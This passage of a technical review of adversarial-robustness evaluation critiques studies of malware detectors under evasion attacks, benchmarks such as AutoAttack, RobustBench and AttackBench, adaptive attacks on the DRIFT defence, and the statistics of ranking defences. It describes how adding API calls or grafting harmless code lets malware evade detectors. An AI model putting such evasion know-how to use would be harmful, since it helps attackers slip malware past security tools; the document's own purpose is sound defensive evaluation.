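The correction is only approximate, because the two tests used different sets of files. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates before testing the defences, and this or some other difference seems to have had a large effect. In the defence test, the undefended detector had a detection rate of 0.304 on grey-box examples with about ten changed features. In the earlier experiment, changing only two features by the same amount had lowered the rate to 0.147. For a single set of files, the true curve can't rise as more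 changes are allowed. Either the files differed a great deal, or the attack with the larger budget transferred worse.

### L2 distances and the decision boundary

Huang and colleagues measured the L2 distances between malware, harmless files and adversarial examples. The distance from malware to its adversarial versions was the shortest, and that from harmless files to adversarial examples was the longest. Both results held as they varied the number of features and the size of the increases. They infer that adversarial examples lie in a blind spot far from the harmless files, not at the boundary between malware and harmless files.

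The distances fit the first half of the inference, since the attack moves malware slightly further from typical harmless files. The second half does not follow. When an altered file evades a detector that flagged the original, the straight line between the two versions must cross the decision boundary, so the altered file is at least as close to the boundary as it is to the original. With two features raised by 0.1 each, the altered file is at most 0.14 from the boundary.

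A detector with two features reproduces the reported order of distances. It computes x₁ − 10x₂ and flags scores above 0.5. A harmless file at (0, 0) scores 0, and malware at (1, 0) scores 1. Raising the malware's second feature by 0.06 creates an adversarial example that scores 0.4, so the detector misses it. The adversarial example is 0.06 from the original malware and slightly farther from the harmless file than the original was (1.002 versus 1), but it is only 0.01 from the decision boundary.

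Without the distances within each group, the averages also don't establish what "far from clean" means, because two harmless programs chosen at random may lie as far apart as a harmless program and an adversarial example. To test whether the adversarial examples lie in a region with no harmless files, an evaluator could compare each one's distance to its nearest harmless file with the usual distance between neighbouring harmless files.

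### One program in a live test

Huang and colleagues also had a security researcher add an API call, chosen with the surrogate, to the source code of a malicious program. The detector was originally 98.43% confident that the program was malware. One added call lowered this to 88.88%, and eight lowered it to 0%.

This test shows that the attack can still work after the modified feature values are turned back into source code, at least for one program. It measures the detector's confidence, which the paper incorrectly calls a detection rate. The result does not support the paper's closing claim that one added API call can bypass the detector, unless "one call" means one type of call. If the detector flags anything above 50% confidence, a single added call would have failed, and the smallest number that works is between two and eight. Running the detector after each addition would have given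 the minimum distance directly.

### Four defences at one attack strength

The researchers then tested adversarial training and three other defences. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities instead of the true labels. Feature squeezing simplifies each input and raises an alarm if this changes the network's output too much. Dimension reduction replaces the 491 features with 19 combinations of them, which leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit.

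| Defence | Unaltered malware flagged | Adversarial examples flagged | Harmless files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.3% | 30.4% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 88.8% | 93.1% | 0.5% |
| Defensive distillation | 57.3% | 57.7% | 57.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.8% or 56.2% | 55.4% | 41.4% |
| Dimension reduction | 91.4% | 91.3% | 32.6% |

Distillation nearly doubles the detection of adversarial examples, from 30.4% to 57.7%, but the last column shows that the distilled network flags every kind of file at the same rate. It therefore does no better than flagging 57% of files at random. A failure this complete may have more to do with how this network was trained than with distillation in general.

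The figure for feature squeezing on unaltered malware, 0.438, is ambiguous. The paper's table lists it as a true negative rate, which makes sense for a method meant to detect altered inputs, since unaltered malware should raise no alarm. On that reading, the method flags 56.2% of unaltered malware and 55.4% of altered malware, so it can't distinguish them. The text describes the figure as the detection rate on malware, which would be only slightly higher than the 41.4% rate at which the method flags harmless files.

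Dimension reduction separates malware from harmless files, but it would raise false alarms on 1,659 of the 5,090 harmless test files, or about a third. The undefended detector would also catch more adversarial examples if its threshold were low enough to flag a third of all harmless files. The paper does not report how many more, which is needed to compare the two detectors.

Adversarial training performs far better than no defense, with more detections and fewer false positives. (The share of harmless files passed is 0.998 in the text and 0.995 in the table, a difference of about 15 files.) The method may not account for all of the improvement, because the retrained network also received ordinary malware from the test collection and additional harmless files, whereas the undefended network had learned only from McAfee's older collection. Newer and more relevant training data could explain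 much of the drop in false positives. A control network trained on the same additional files, without the adversarial examples, would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the extra data.

The other reason is that the training and test examples came from the same surrogate and the same attack, which raised about ten features by 0.1 in both cases. The 93.1% therefore measures how well the network recognises a kind of alteration it has already seen. An attacker facing the new detector would build new examples against it, perhaps with other API calls or larger increases. Huang and colleagues call defence against a strong adaptive attack an open challenge. To show that adversarial training moved the decision boundary away from malware, they would have had to rerun the white-box attack on the retrained network and plot its curve at several strengths.

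### Curves from newer Android and Windows evaluations

According to *EXE-Bench*, published evaluations of Windows malware detectors use settings too different for their results to be compared directly. Some recent studies report attack strength and false positives together. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) measures Windows detectors at a 1% false positive rate while an attack inserts increasing amounts of content from legitimate programs into 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) reports the attack success rate within k changed features and the median number of changes among successful attacks.

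*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry in an Android malware competition at a 2025 security conference and lists results for its rivals. The detectors learned from 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test used 1,250 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps from 2020 to 2022. The attack could query each detector without limit, see its confidence scores and change up to 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features. Detectors that flagged more than 1% of harmless apps could not compete.

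| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Weak adversarial training | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |

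DREBIN, a linear SVM, detects almost as much unaltered malware as DeepTrust but practically none after 25 changes. SecSVM is also linear, but its training forces the weights to be more even, and it still detects 15.0%. Enforcing even weights in training can therefore help, although Zhang and colleagues found that evenness did not predict the security of their linear classifiers. SecSVM and the weakly adversarially trained network swap ranks between 25 and 50 changes, but the gaps are 26 and 13 apps out of 1,250, so this may be chance.

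Unlike the McAfee study, this evaluation has several budgets, a limit on false positives and an attack that queries each defended detector instead of reusing old examples. It still leaves out the steepest part of the curve. DREBIN and XGBoost have already collapsed at 25 changes, and the table doesn't show whether 3 changes or 20 were needed.

The limit on false positives also doesn't make the detectors' false positive rates equal. DeepTrust flagged 49 of the 5,000 harmless apps and SecSVM flagged 22, so SecSVM could have used a lower threshold and caught more malware. This probably explains only part of the gap between 43.3% and 15.0%. Unequal false positive rates matter more in a separate experiment, in which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues dropped the limit to study how DeepTrust works. They combined an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, either in a sequence or by averaging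 their scores. At 25 changes, the sequence detected 40.1% of malware and flagged 1.66% of harmless apps, while averaging detected 21.3% and flagged 0.52%. The sequence flagged more harmless apps in all four pairings they tried, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the sequence from the effect of flagging apps more readily.

DeepTrust's curve may also overstate its robustness, for a reason similar to the one that applied to the neural networks of 2013. DeepTrust outputs its first network's score if that is at least 0.78 and otherwise uses a second network. If an attack lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.78 and its next change lowers the first network's score to 0.76, DeepTrust switches to the second network, which may output 0.95. An attack guided only by DeepTrust's output would treat this change as a failure, even though it got past the first network. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues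 present this disruption of the attack's search as a strength of the design. It may be much less effective against an attacker who knows the design, because that attacker could lower both networks' scores at once. The competition did not test this.

The competition also ran a second attack, which modified real app files without knowledge of the detector, again with at most 100 changed features. DeepTrust detected 77.7% of these apps, compared with 19.9% in the first attack. C-PCT, a network designed for continual retraining, detected fewer apps than SecSVM in the first attack (0.2% against 5.4%) but more in the second (35.8% against 11.7%). A budget of 100 features is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the evaluator also states what the attacker knows.

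### A detector with a flat curve

If the attacker can only add features, as in the McAfee study, it is possible to know the whole curve without running an attack. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector whose score never falls when the attacker adds a feature. MalSets converts each feature of an app into a list of 200 non-negative numbers, takes the largest value in each of the 200 positions, and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. An added feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. Malware that MalSets detects therefore stays detected however much harmless code the attacker adds, so MalSets's security evaluation curve is a horizontal line.

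The guarantee makes the detector worse at telling malware from harmless apps, because harmless features can no longer lower an app's score. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must give it at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues measure this loss with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malware. Over 30 months of apps from Google's store, MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for a version without the guarantee and 23.9% for the best earlier detector with the same kind of guarantee.

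They tested five attacks, each of which could graft up to 100 fragments of harmless apps onto a malicious one, and counted successes only among apps that the detector had flagged before the attack. They adapted the white-box attack to the structure of MalSets, but it never succeeded against that detector. The same attack hid at least 95.7% of detected malware from all but one of the existing detectors without a guarantee. Even fragments chosen at random hid 62% on average from the detectors without a guarantee. Random additions had no such effect on the McAfee detector, but Huang and colleagues added at most a handful of API calls, whereas a fragment can bring many features.

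The experiments also cover detectors that retrain each month on 400 apps labelled by an analyst. When the attacked apps were among those available for labelling, the white-box success rate against DRMD, the strongest of the existing detectors, fell from 100% to 26%. A curve for a fixed detector can't show this recovery. But DRMD's F1 score also fell, from 43.6% without an attack to 32.3%, below that of MalSets.

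Herzog and colleagues report only the results for up to 100 fragments, so their experiments show that unprotected detectors fail under a heavy attack but not how few fragments are enough to make them fail. MalSets performs worse than an unprotected detector when there is no attack, but its performance stays level as the attack grows, while the unprotected detector's falls. Someone who expects attackers to graft two or three fragments would need to know at how many fragments MalSets becomes the better choice.

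## Benchmarks of many attacks and defences

Published evaluations of malware detectors are hard to compare because their settings differ. A benchmark avoids this problem by running the same attacks on many classifiers under the same rules. The most developed benchmarks test image classifiers.

### One agreed threat

The usual standard for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size, known as APGD. One of these raises the loss normally used in training. The other uses a ratio of differences between the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this ratio, so very large scores cannot stall the attack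 as they can stall ordinary PGD. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and needs only the network's scores, not its gradient.

The four attacks run one after another, each on the images where the earlier ones failed to fool the model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Attacks with the same success rate often succeed on different images, so together they succeed on more images than any one of them does.

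*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this attack. It limits perturbations to 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations.

The argument for a fixed budget rests mostly on the flaws of earlier benchmarks. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst result, and tested defences against changes they had not been trained to resist. RobustML relied on outsiders to submit attacks, which they did too rarely. The attack on RobustBench has nothing to tune, so people who propose a defence can't make it look stronger by tuning the attack badly. The budgets are small enough that the true label should not change. A single figure per network also makes progress easy to follow. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 kept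 44.0% robust accuracy, and the best entry in 2021 kept 66.6%. Two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 kept less than 0.3%.

The leaderboard compares trained networks, so scores depend on network size and training data as well as the defence. Three entries use the same training recipe on networks of different sizes and score 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6%. A new training method tested on a larger network could therefore gain almost four points from size alone. Additional training images also raise scores, and the leaderboard marks the entries that used them.

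Croce and colleagues also exclude defences whose networks have mostly zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for every input. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. The exclusion keeps the figures dependable, but an operator considering a randomised defence won't find it on the leaderboard.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detection methods recognise nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters with it. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective at higher image resolutions, unlike other methods. The ease of detection matters to anyone who runs such a detection method alongside the classifier. Robust accuracy can still be a correct description of the classifier alone,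 and an attacker who knew about the detection method would try to fool both.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, with no indication of how far the true figure lies below it. Cinà and colleagues approached this problem in AttackBench by ranking the attacks instead of the defences. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. (They report 815 experiments, although the counts they list add up to 650.)

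AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. A limit on steps would be unfair because some attacks need several passes per step. AttackBench wraps each network in a program that counts the passes. After the 2,000th, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, which halts the attack's progress without crashing its code. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change to the image, since many implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

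AttackBench runs each fixed-budget attack ten times with different values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then narrows the range between those two values. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

For each image, AttackBench then takes the smallest distance that any attack found. These minimum distances form the best-attack envelope, which is the lowest security evaluation curve the whole pool can produce. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and this envelope:

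attack optimality = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the envelope)

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the envelope reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the envelope scores 100%, and one that fools no correctly classified image within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose two attacks, P and Q, find these distances for ten images, one of which the network already gets wrong.

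| | Distances found | Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack P | 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 3.3 |
| Attack Q | 0, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 3.4 |
| Envelope | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 3.0 |

Clean accuracy ρ(0) is 0.9 and ε₀ is 6, so ρ(0) × ε₀ is 5.4. P scores (5.4 − 3.3) / (5.4 − 3.0) = 87.5%, and Q scores 83.3%.

Both scores depend on the other attacks in the pool. If a new attack fools the last two images at a distance of 4, the envelope's area falls to 2.6 and ε₀ falls to 5. P and Q then both score 73.7%, although neither has changed.

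The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If the last image needed a change of 60 instead of 6, P would score 99.3% with the same error on the third image. Scores of 98% and 99% can therefore hide a difference that matters at small budgets.

AttackBench averages the scores over the networks for each data set and norm. On CIFAR-10, the best attack under L0, σ-zero, scored 98.4%, and the best under L∞, a version of APGD, scored 97.6%. The best attacks under L1 and L2 scored about 93%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best one misses some small changes that others find. Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of each step independently of the size of the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size.

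### One attack, two libraries

The most surprising differences are between implementations of the same attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues trace the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original code. The extra starts use up some of the 2,000 passes allowed, leaving too few for the search to try smaller budgets.

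In the ten-image example, a score of 90.9% corresponds to an area of 3.2 and a score of 26% to an area of 4.8. The true area is at most 3.0, so an evaluator who picked the weaker version would overstate the mean distance by more than half.

The 26% applies to ART's default settings under this cap. With unlimited passes, extra starting points could not weaken the attack. The benchmark's tables also label the better version "APGD-ℓ1" and the ART version "APGD", so the two may differ in more than the number of starting points.

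The choice of loss can matter as much. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97% under L∞ in the AdvLib library, which uses the ratio of score differences by default, but 39.1% in the original code, which used the ordinary training loss. Using an attack's original code therefore does not guarantee a strong attack.

Other faults are programming errors. One library's version of the DeepFool attack crashes when an image's label equals the number of classes, and another library's version of an L0 attack crashes while trimming the change to its permitted size. The attack by Brendel and colleagues should succeed every time, because it starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class. In AttackBench, however, the Foolbox library's version succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L2, even with no limit on the distance. This probably reflects a problem in the set-up rather than a weakness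 in the method. *Evaluating the Evaluators* advises practitioners to check an implementation before using it to test robustness, particularly where regulation requires such a test.

### Scoring defences over all budgets

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues use the AttackBench score to assemble a set of attacks, which they then use to rank defences. They call the score the attack optimality index (AOI) and the envelope the attack frontier.

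The team starts empty. At each step, a program gives one attack more passes, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000, choosing the attack and number of passes that raise the average AOI most per added pass. It stops when the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes count as separate candidates. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes, because more would rarely improve on what the others find. The L2 team doesn't include DDN, which ranked first under L2 in AttackBench. Even the best single attack can add little to a team if the other attacks find the same changes.

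The researchers chose the teams on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the teams did not depend much on the particular networks used to choose them.

To rank defences, they reverse the envelope. For each image, they take the largest of the distances that the attack team needed on the different networks. These distances describe an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its curve is the defence frontier. The defence optimality index (DOI) is

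DOI = area under the defence's curve / area under the defence frontier

With two defences and four images, the calculation looks like this:

| | Distances | Area | DOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 0, 2, 3, 7 | 3.0 | 86% |
| Defence B | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Frontier | 2, 2, 3, 7 | 3.5 | 100% |

The DOI divides every defence's area under the curve by the same number, so it ranks defences exactly as the area does. If the attacks stay the same, adding a defence to the pool can lower the scores of all the others but cannot change their order. The index also has the same weaknesses as the area. For example, defence A ranks first because of a single image at distance 7, although it misclassifies another image before any attack.

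### Rank changes by budget and by norm

Scionis and colleagues applied the index to 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each. They also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how the ranking of the defences changes with the budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two. So the crossings that Risse and colleagues proved possible are common among real defences.

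Some of this movement is probably noise. Many curves lie close together at very small and very large budgets, so a few images can move a network several places. But some of the reversals are large. At the L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks (C19) had 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks (C9) had 58.9%. C9 overtook C19 at larger budgets and had a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

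Under L∞, the ranking of defences at the standard budget is a better guide to their ranking at larger budgets. The researchers found only one pair of defences that swapped ranks above the standard budget, so most of the rank changes under L∞ must occur at smaller budgets.

The choice of norm matters more. The table shows how the winner under each norm, and C9, rank by DOI among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, with scores in brackets.

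| Defence | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C16 | L0 | 1 (72%) | 18 (17%) | 18 (20%) | 18 (14%) |
| C8 | L1 | 3 (63%) | 1 (82%) | 3 (74%) | 16 (43%) |
| C11 | L2 | 5 (50%) | 2 (64%) | 1 (82%) | 12 (55%) |
| C6 | L∞ | 13 (36%) | 14 (26%) | 16 (54%) | 1 (88%) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 (65%) | 3 (60%) | 7 (60%) | 15 (46%) |

Under each norm, the top-ranked model was trained against that norm. C6 ranks first under L∞ but falls into the bottom half under the other three norms. C9 was trained against three norms together but ranks only 15th under L∞. C11, trained against L2 alone, performs most evenly across the norms here, but a buyer who saw only an L∞ leaderboard would have no reason to consider C11.

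The rankings change less between norms on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks, and three networks from one research group rank in the top four under every norm. The reversals on CIFAR-10 are therefore due in good part to the variety of norms its networks were trained against.

The network with the best DOI may not be the most robust at a fixed budget. C6 leads in the DOI, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 66.5%, compared with 67.8% for each of two other networks. Its lead in the DOI comes from other parts of the curve.

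### Where AutoAttack holds its own

The attack teams can replace AutoAttack only if they are at least as strong. Scionis and colleagues compared the two at the standard budgets and allowed the teams 12,000 passes. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Team at least as strong, 13 new defences | Mean difference on those 13 | Team at least as strong, all 30 defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
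| L1 | 10 | Team 0.6 points lower | 20 |
| L2 | 13 | Team 1.5 points lower | 29 |
| L∞ | 5 | AutoAttack 0.2 points lower | 13 |

Under L∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack is slightly stronger and needs less computation. It used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 new defences, because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network. This gives one point on the curve, while the team's 12,000 passes give the whole curve.

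The largest gap is under L2 on ImageNet, where one network had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the team. AutoAttack therefore overstated the network's robust accuracy by about a third.

Over the whole curve, the teams match or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 new defences even under L∞. This comparison deserves less weight because the researchers estimated AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between results at ten budgets. Many of the differences in AOI are only a few tenths of a point, and this approximation alone could produce differences that small.

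The teams come in three sizes, each extending the smaller one, so an evaluator can sometimes reject a new defence early. Suppose the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already lower everywhere than an established defence's curve after 12,000. The evaluator can then stop testing, because more passes can only lower the new defence's curve further. The researchers call this comparison conclusive, but it is conclusive only for this set of attacks, because both curves are upper bounds.

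They acknowledge three limits. Both indices are relative to a pool of attacks or defences, so they have published a fixed pool for others to use. Building the attack frontier requires first running every attack on the reference networks, and the 12,000 passes don't include those runs. The pool also contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so it can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients or include steps without gradients. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

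### Signs that an attack has failed

A weak attack and a robust network both produce a high curve, so an evaluator needs other evidence that the attack worked. The simplest check is whether the curve reaches zero. An attacker with no limit on the change can replace the image with a picture of something else, so any working attack must succeed on every image. Cinà and colleagues therefore record each attack's success rate with no limit on distance. ART's version of DeepFool succeeded on only 85% of images under L2 on CIFAR-10.

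Passing this check proves little, however, because an attack can pass with changes far larger than necessary. The fast gradient method, which takes a single step, eventually succeeded on 97.6% of the images under L2 but had an optimality score of only 37.9%. The ART version of APGD that scored 26% succeeded on 98.8%.

A second check is to give the attack more steps. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished and the earlier figure was too high. If it stays the same, the attack may have found adversarial examples for nearly all the vulnerable images, or it may be stuck on images where the gradient is zero or misleading, where more steps won't help. To find out which, the evaluator can try another loss, other starting points and an attack that doesn't use gradients. For example, if robust accuracy is 60% after both 20 and 1,000 steps, and one of these changes lowers it to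 30%, the first attack was stuck.

A black-box attack beating a white-box one is also a bad sign, since the white-box attacker has more information. This happened with k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and its black-box attack, Square Attack, accounted for more than ten points of the drop after the gradient-based attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which left 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks.

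Some evaluators also record how the loss and gradient behave during an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Average losses and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar in adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracy. The number of attack steps before the first error distinguished these networks better. The study covers only one small architecture and one data set, but it gives a reason not to accept a smooth loss curve as proof that an evaluation is sound.

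### Attacks designed for the defence

No fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks to RobustBench. The defence in *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) shows the difference an adaptive attack makes. Each time DRIFT processes an image, it picks one of four small filters at random and places it in front of an existing image classifier. Training pushes the gradients through the four filters to point in different directions, so that a change designed for one filter is less likely to work on the others.

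In the non-adaptive test, the attacker knows the classifier but not that the filters exist, so this is a transfer attack from the unprotected classifier to the protected one. PGD left ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, with 74.7% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. Guesmi and Shafique describe these figures as an "upper bound" on robustness and refer readers to their adaptive tests.

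The adaptive attacker knows about the filters and averages the gradient over several random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table shows the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16 under PGD. With DRIFT in place, the model classifies about 80% of unaltered images correctly.

| L∞ budget | Non-adaptive | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
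| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 8/255, the non-adaptive test overstates robust accuracy by about 50 points. The main comparison with other defences uses five draws, but at 4/255, using 20 instead lowers robust accuracy by another 19 points. Going from 10 draws to 20 accounts for almost six of those points, so the 38.6% measured with 20 draws is also an upper bound, and 40 draws might well lower it further.

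The non-adaptive test also makes the wrong design look better. Guesmi and Shafique trained versions of the filters with and without the two parts of the training objective that push gradients apart. One part compares the filters' own gradients, and the other compares the gradients of the classifier's scores through each filter. The figures are again for ViT-B/16 at 4/255, with five draws in the adaptive attack.

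| Parts that push gradients apart | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Filter gradients | 75.3% | 40.1% |
| Score gradients | 76.5% | 49.7% |
| Both | 74.7% | 56.7% |

The full method looks worst in the non-adaptive column and best in the adaptive one. It is harder to tell how much of its 48-point advantage over the simplest version is real robustness. The training may protect the classifier, but it also makes the filters' gradients disagree, which weakens the attack by making its average over five draws noisier. Attacking all four versions with 20 or more draws would help separate the two effects.

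Using more techniques against defences also doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. The researchers ran a second adaptive attack that replaces the filters' gradients with a simple approximation, a method meant for defences whose gradients can't be computed. DRIFT's gradients can be computed, and the approximation weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy at 64.2% instead of 56.7%. The lower figure is the one to report. DRIFT also passed checks that its gradients don't vanish and that its loss changes smoothly around an image, yet its robust accuracy continued to fall with more draws.

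### How many images a ranking needs

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy on a sample of images. If a network's true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 1,000 images and p = 0.5, the margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00025 = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. It falls to 1.4 points with 5,000 images, the number RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and to 1 point with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The DRIFT tests seem to have used far fewer images. Almost all the percentages for two older defences in DRIFT's ResNet results are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests 189 images and a margin of about 7 points.

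This error is separate from the randomness in the attack. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. The result barely changes between runs on the same images, but a different set of 10,000 images could easily shift it by half a point.

For two networks tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points near 50%. Benchmarks normally test all networks on the same images, which permits a paired comparison. Images that both networks get right under attack, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them. Only the images on which they disagree do. If b images survive on network A alone and c survive on network B alone, the difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin is roughly

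1.96 × √(b + c) / n

Suppose A keeps 500 of 1,000 images and B keeps 470.

| | Survive only on A | Survive only on B | Difference | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar networks | 50 | 20 | 3 points | 1.6 points |
| Dissimilar networks | 250 | 220 | 3 points | 4.2 points |

The two robust accuracies are the same in both rows, but the test gives good evidence that A is better only in the first. A reader can't tell which row applies from the two percentages alone, so a benchmark has to publish the result for each image. AttackBench makes this possible by storing the distance for every image under a code computed from the image.

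In *Adversarial Frontiers*, C6 classified 665 of the 1,000 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the two networks ahead of it each classified 678 correctly. Either network's 13-image lead is statistically significant at the 5% level only if that network and C6 disagree on fewer than 44 images. Ranking 20 defences involves 190 pairwise comparisons. If all 20 were equally robust, about nine or ten pairs would still appear to differ at that level by chance, so an evaluator who reports a full ranking should use a stricter threshold or group the defences that the test can't separate.

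## Transfer experiments across many models

Benchmarks of attacks and defences mostly assume that the attacker has a copy of the network under test. An attacker who has only a surrogate relies on attacks transferring to the target, and published transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation, which is that transfer depends on the target's sensitivity to input changes, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

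### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer for an input gets worse. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. A small change r raises the target's loss by about r·g. With an L2 budget of ε, an attacker who knows the target moves a distance ε along g, which raises the loss by about ε × ‖g‖₂. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along ĝ instead, and the target's loss rises by about

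ε × ‖g‖₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖g‖₂ is the target's sensitivity, and cos θ is the alignment.

If ‖g‖₂ is 4 and the budget is 0.5, a direct attack raises the loss by 2, and a transferred attack with cos θ = 0.3 raises it by 0.6. If the target were ten times less sensitive, these increases would fall to 0.2 and 0.06. If the alignment were ten times lower instead, the transferred attack would also raise the loss by only 0.06, but the direct attack would still raise it by 2. The transfer rate would be low in both cases, but only the less sensitive target would be robust.

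A surrogate's variability is how much its loss at a given input changes when the attacker trains the same type of model on different samples of data. When variability is high, the attack climbs towards peaks in the loss that are specific to one surrogate and that the target probably lacks. Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware, using strong and weak regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small). Weakly regularised targets had larger gradients and were easier to fool. Strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss is smoother and more stable, generally produced examples that transferred better.

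The formula is an approximation for small changes to the input. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the input changes, so the formula is more useful for explaining tendencies than for predicting transfer rates.

### Small distances and high transfer rates

The same geometry explains why examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary transfer poorly. Suppose both models are linear, with cos θ = 0.5, and four inputs lie 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 from each model's boundary. An attack that moves an input straight towards the surrogate's boundary moves it only half as far towards the target's.

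| Attack on the surrogate | Mean L2 distance | Fools the surrogate | Fools the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum-norm | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fixed budget of 2 | 2.0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
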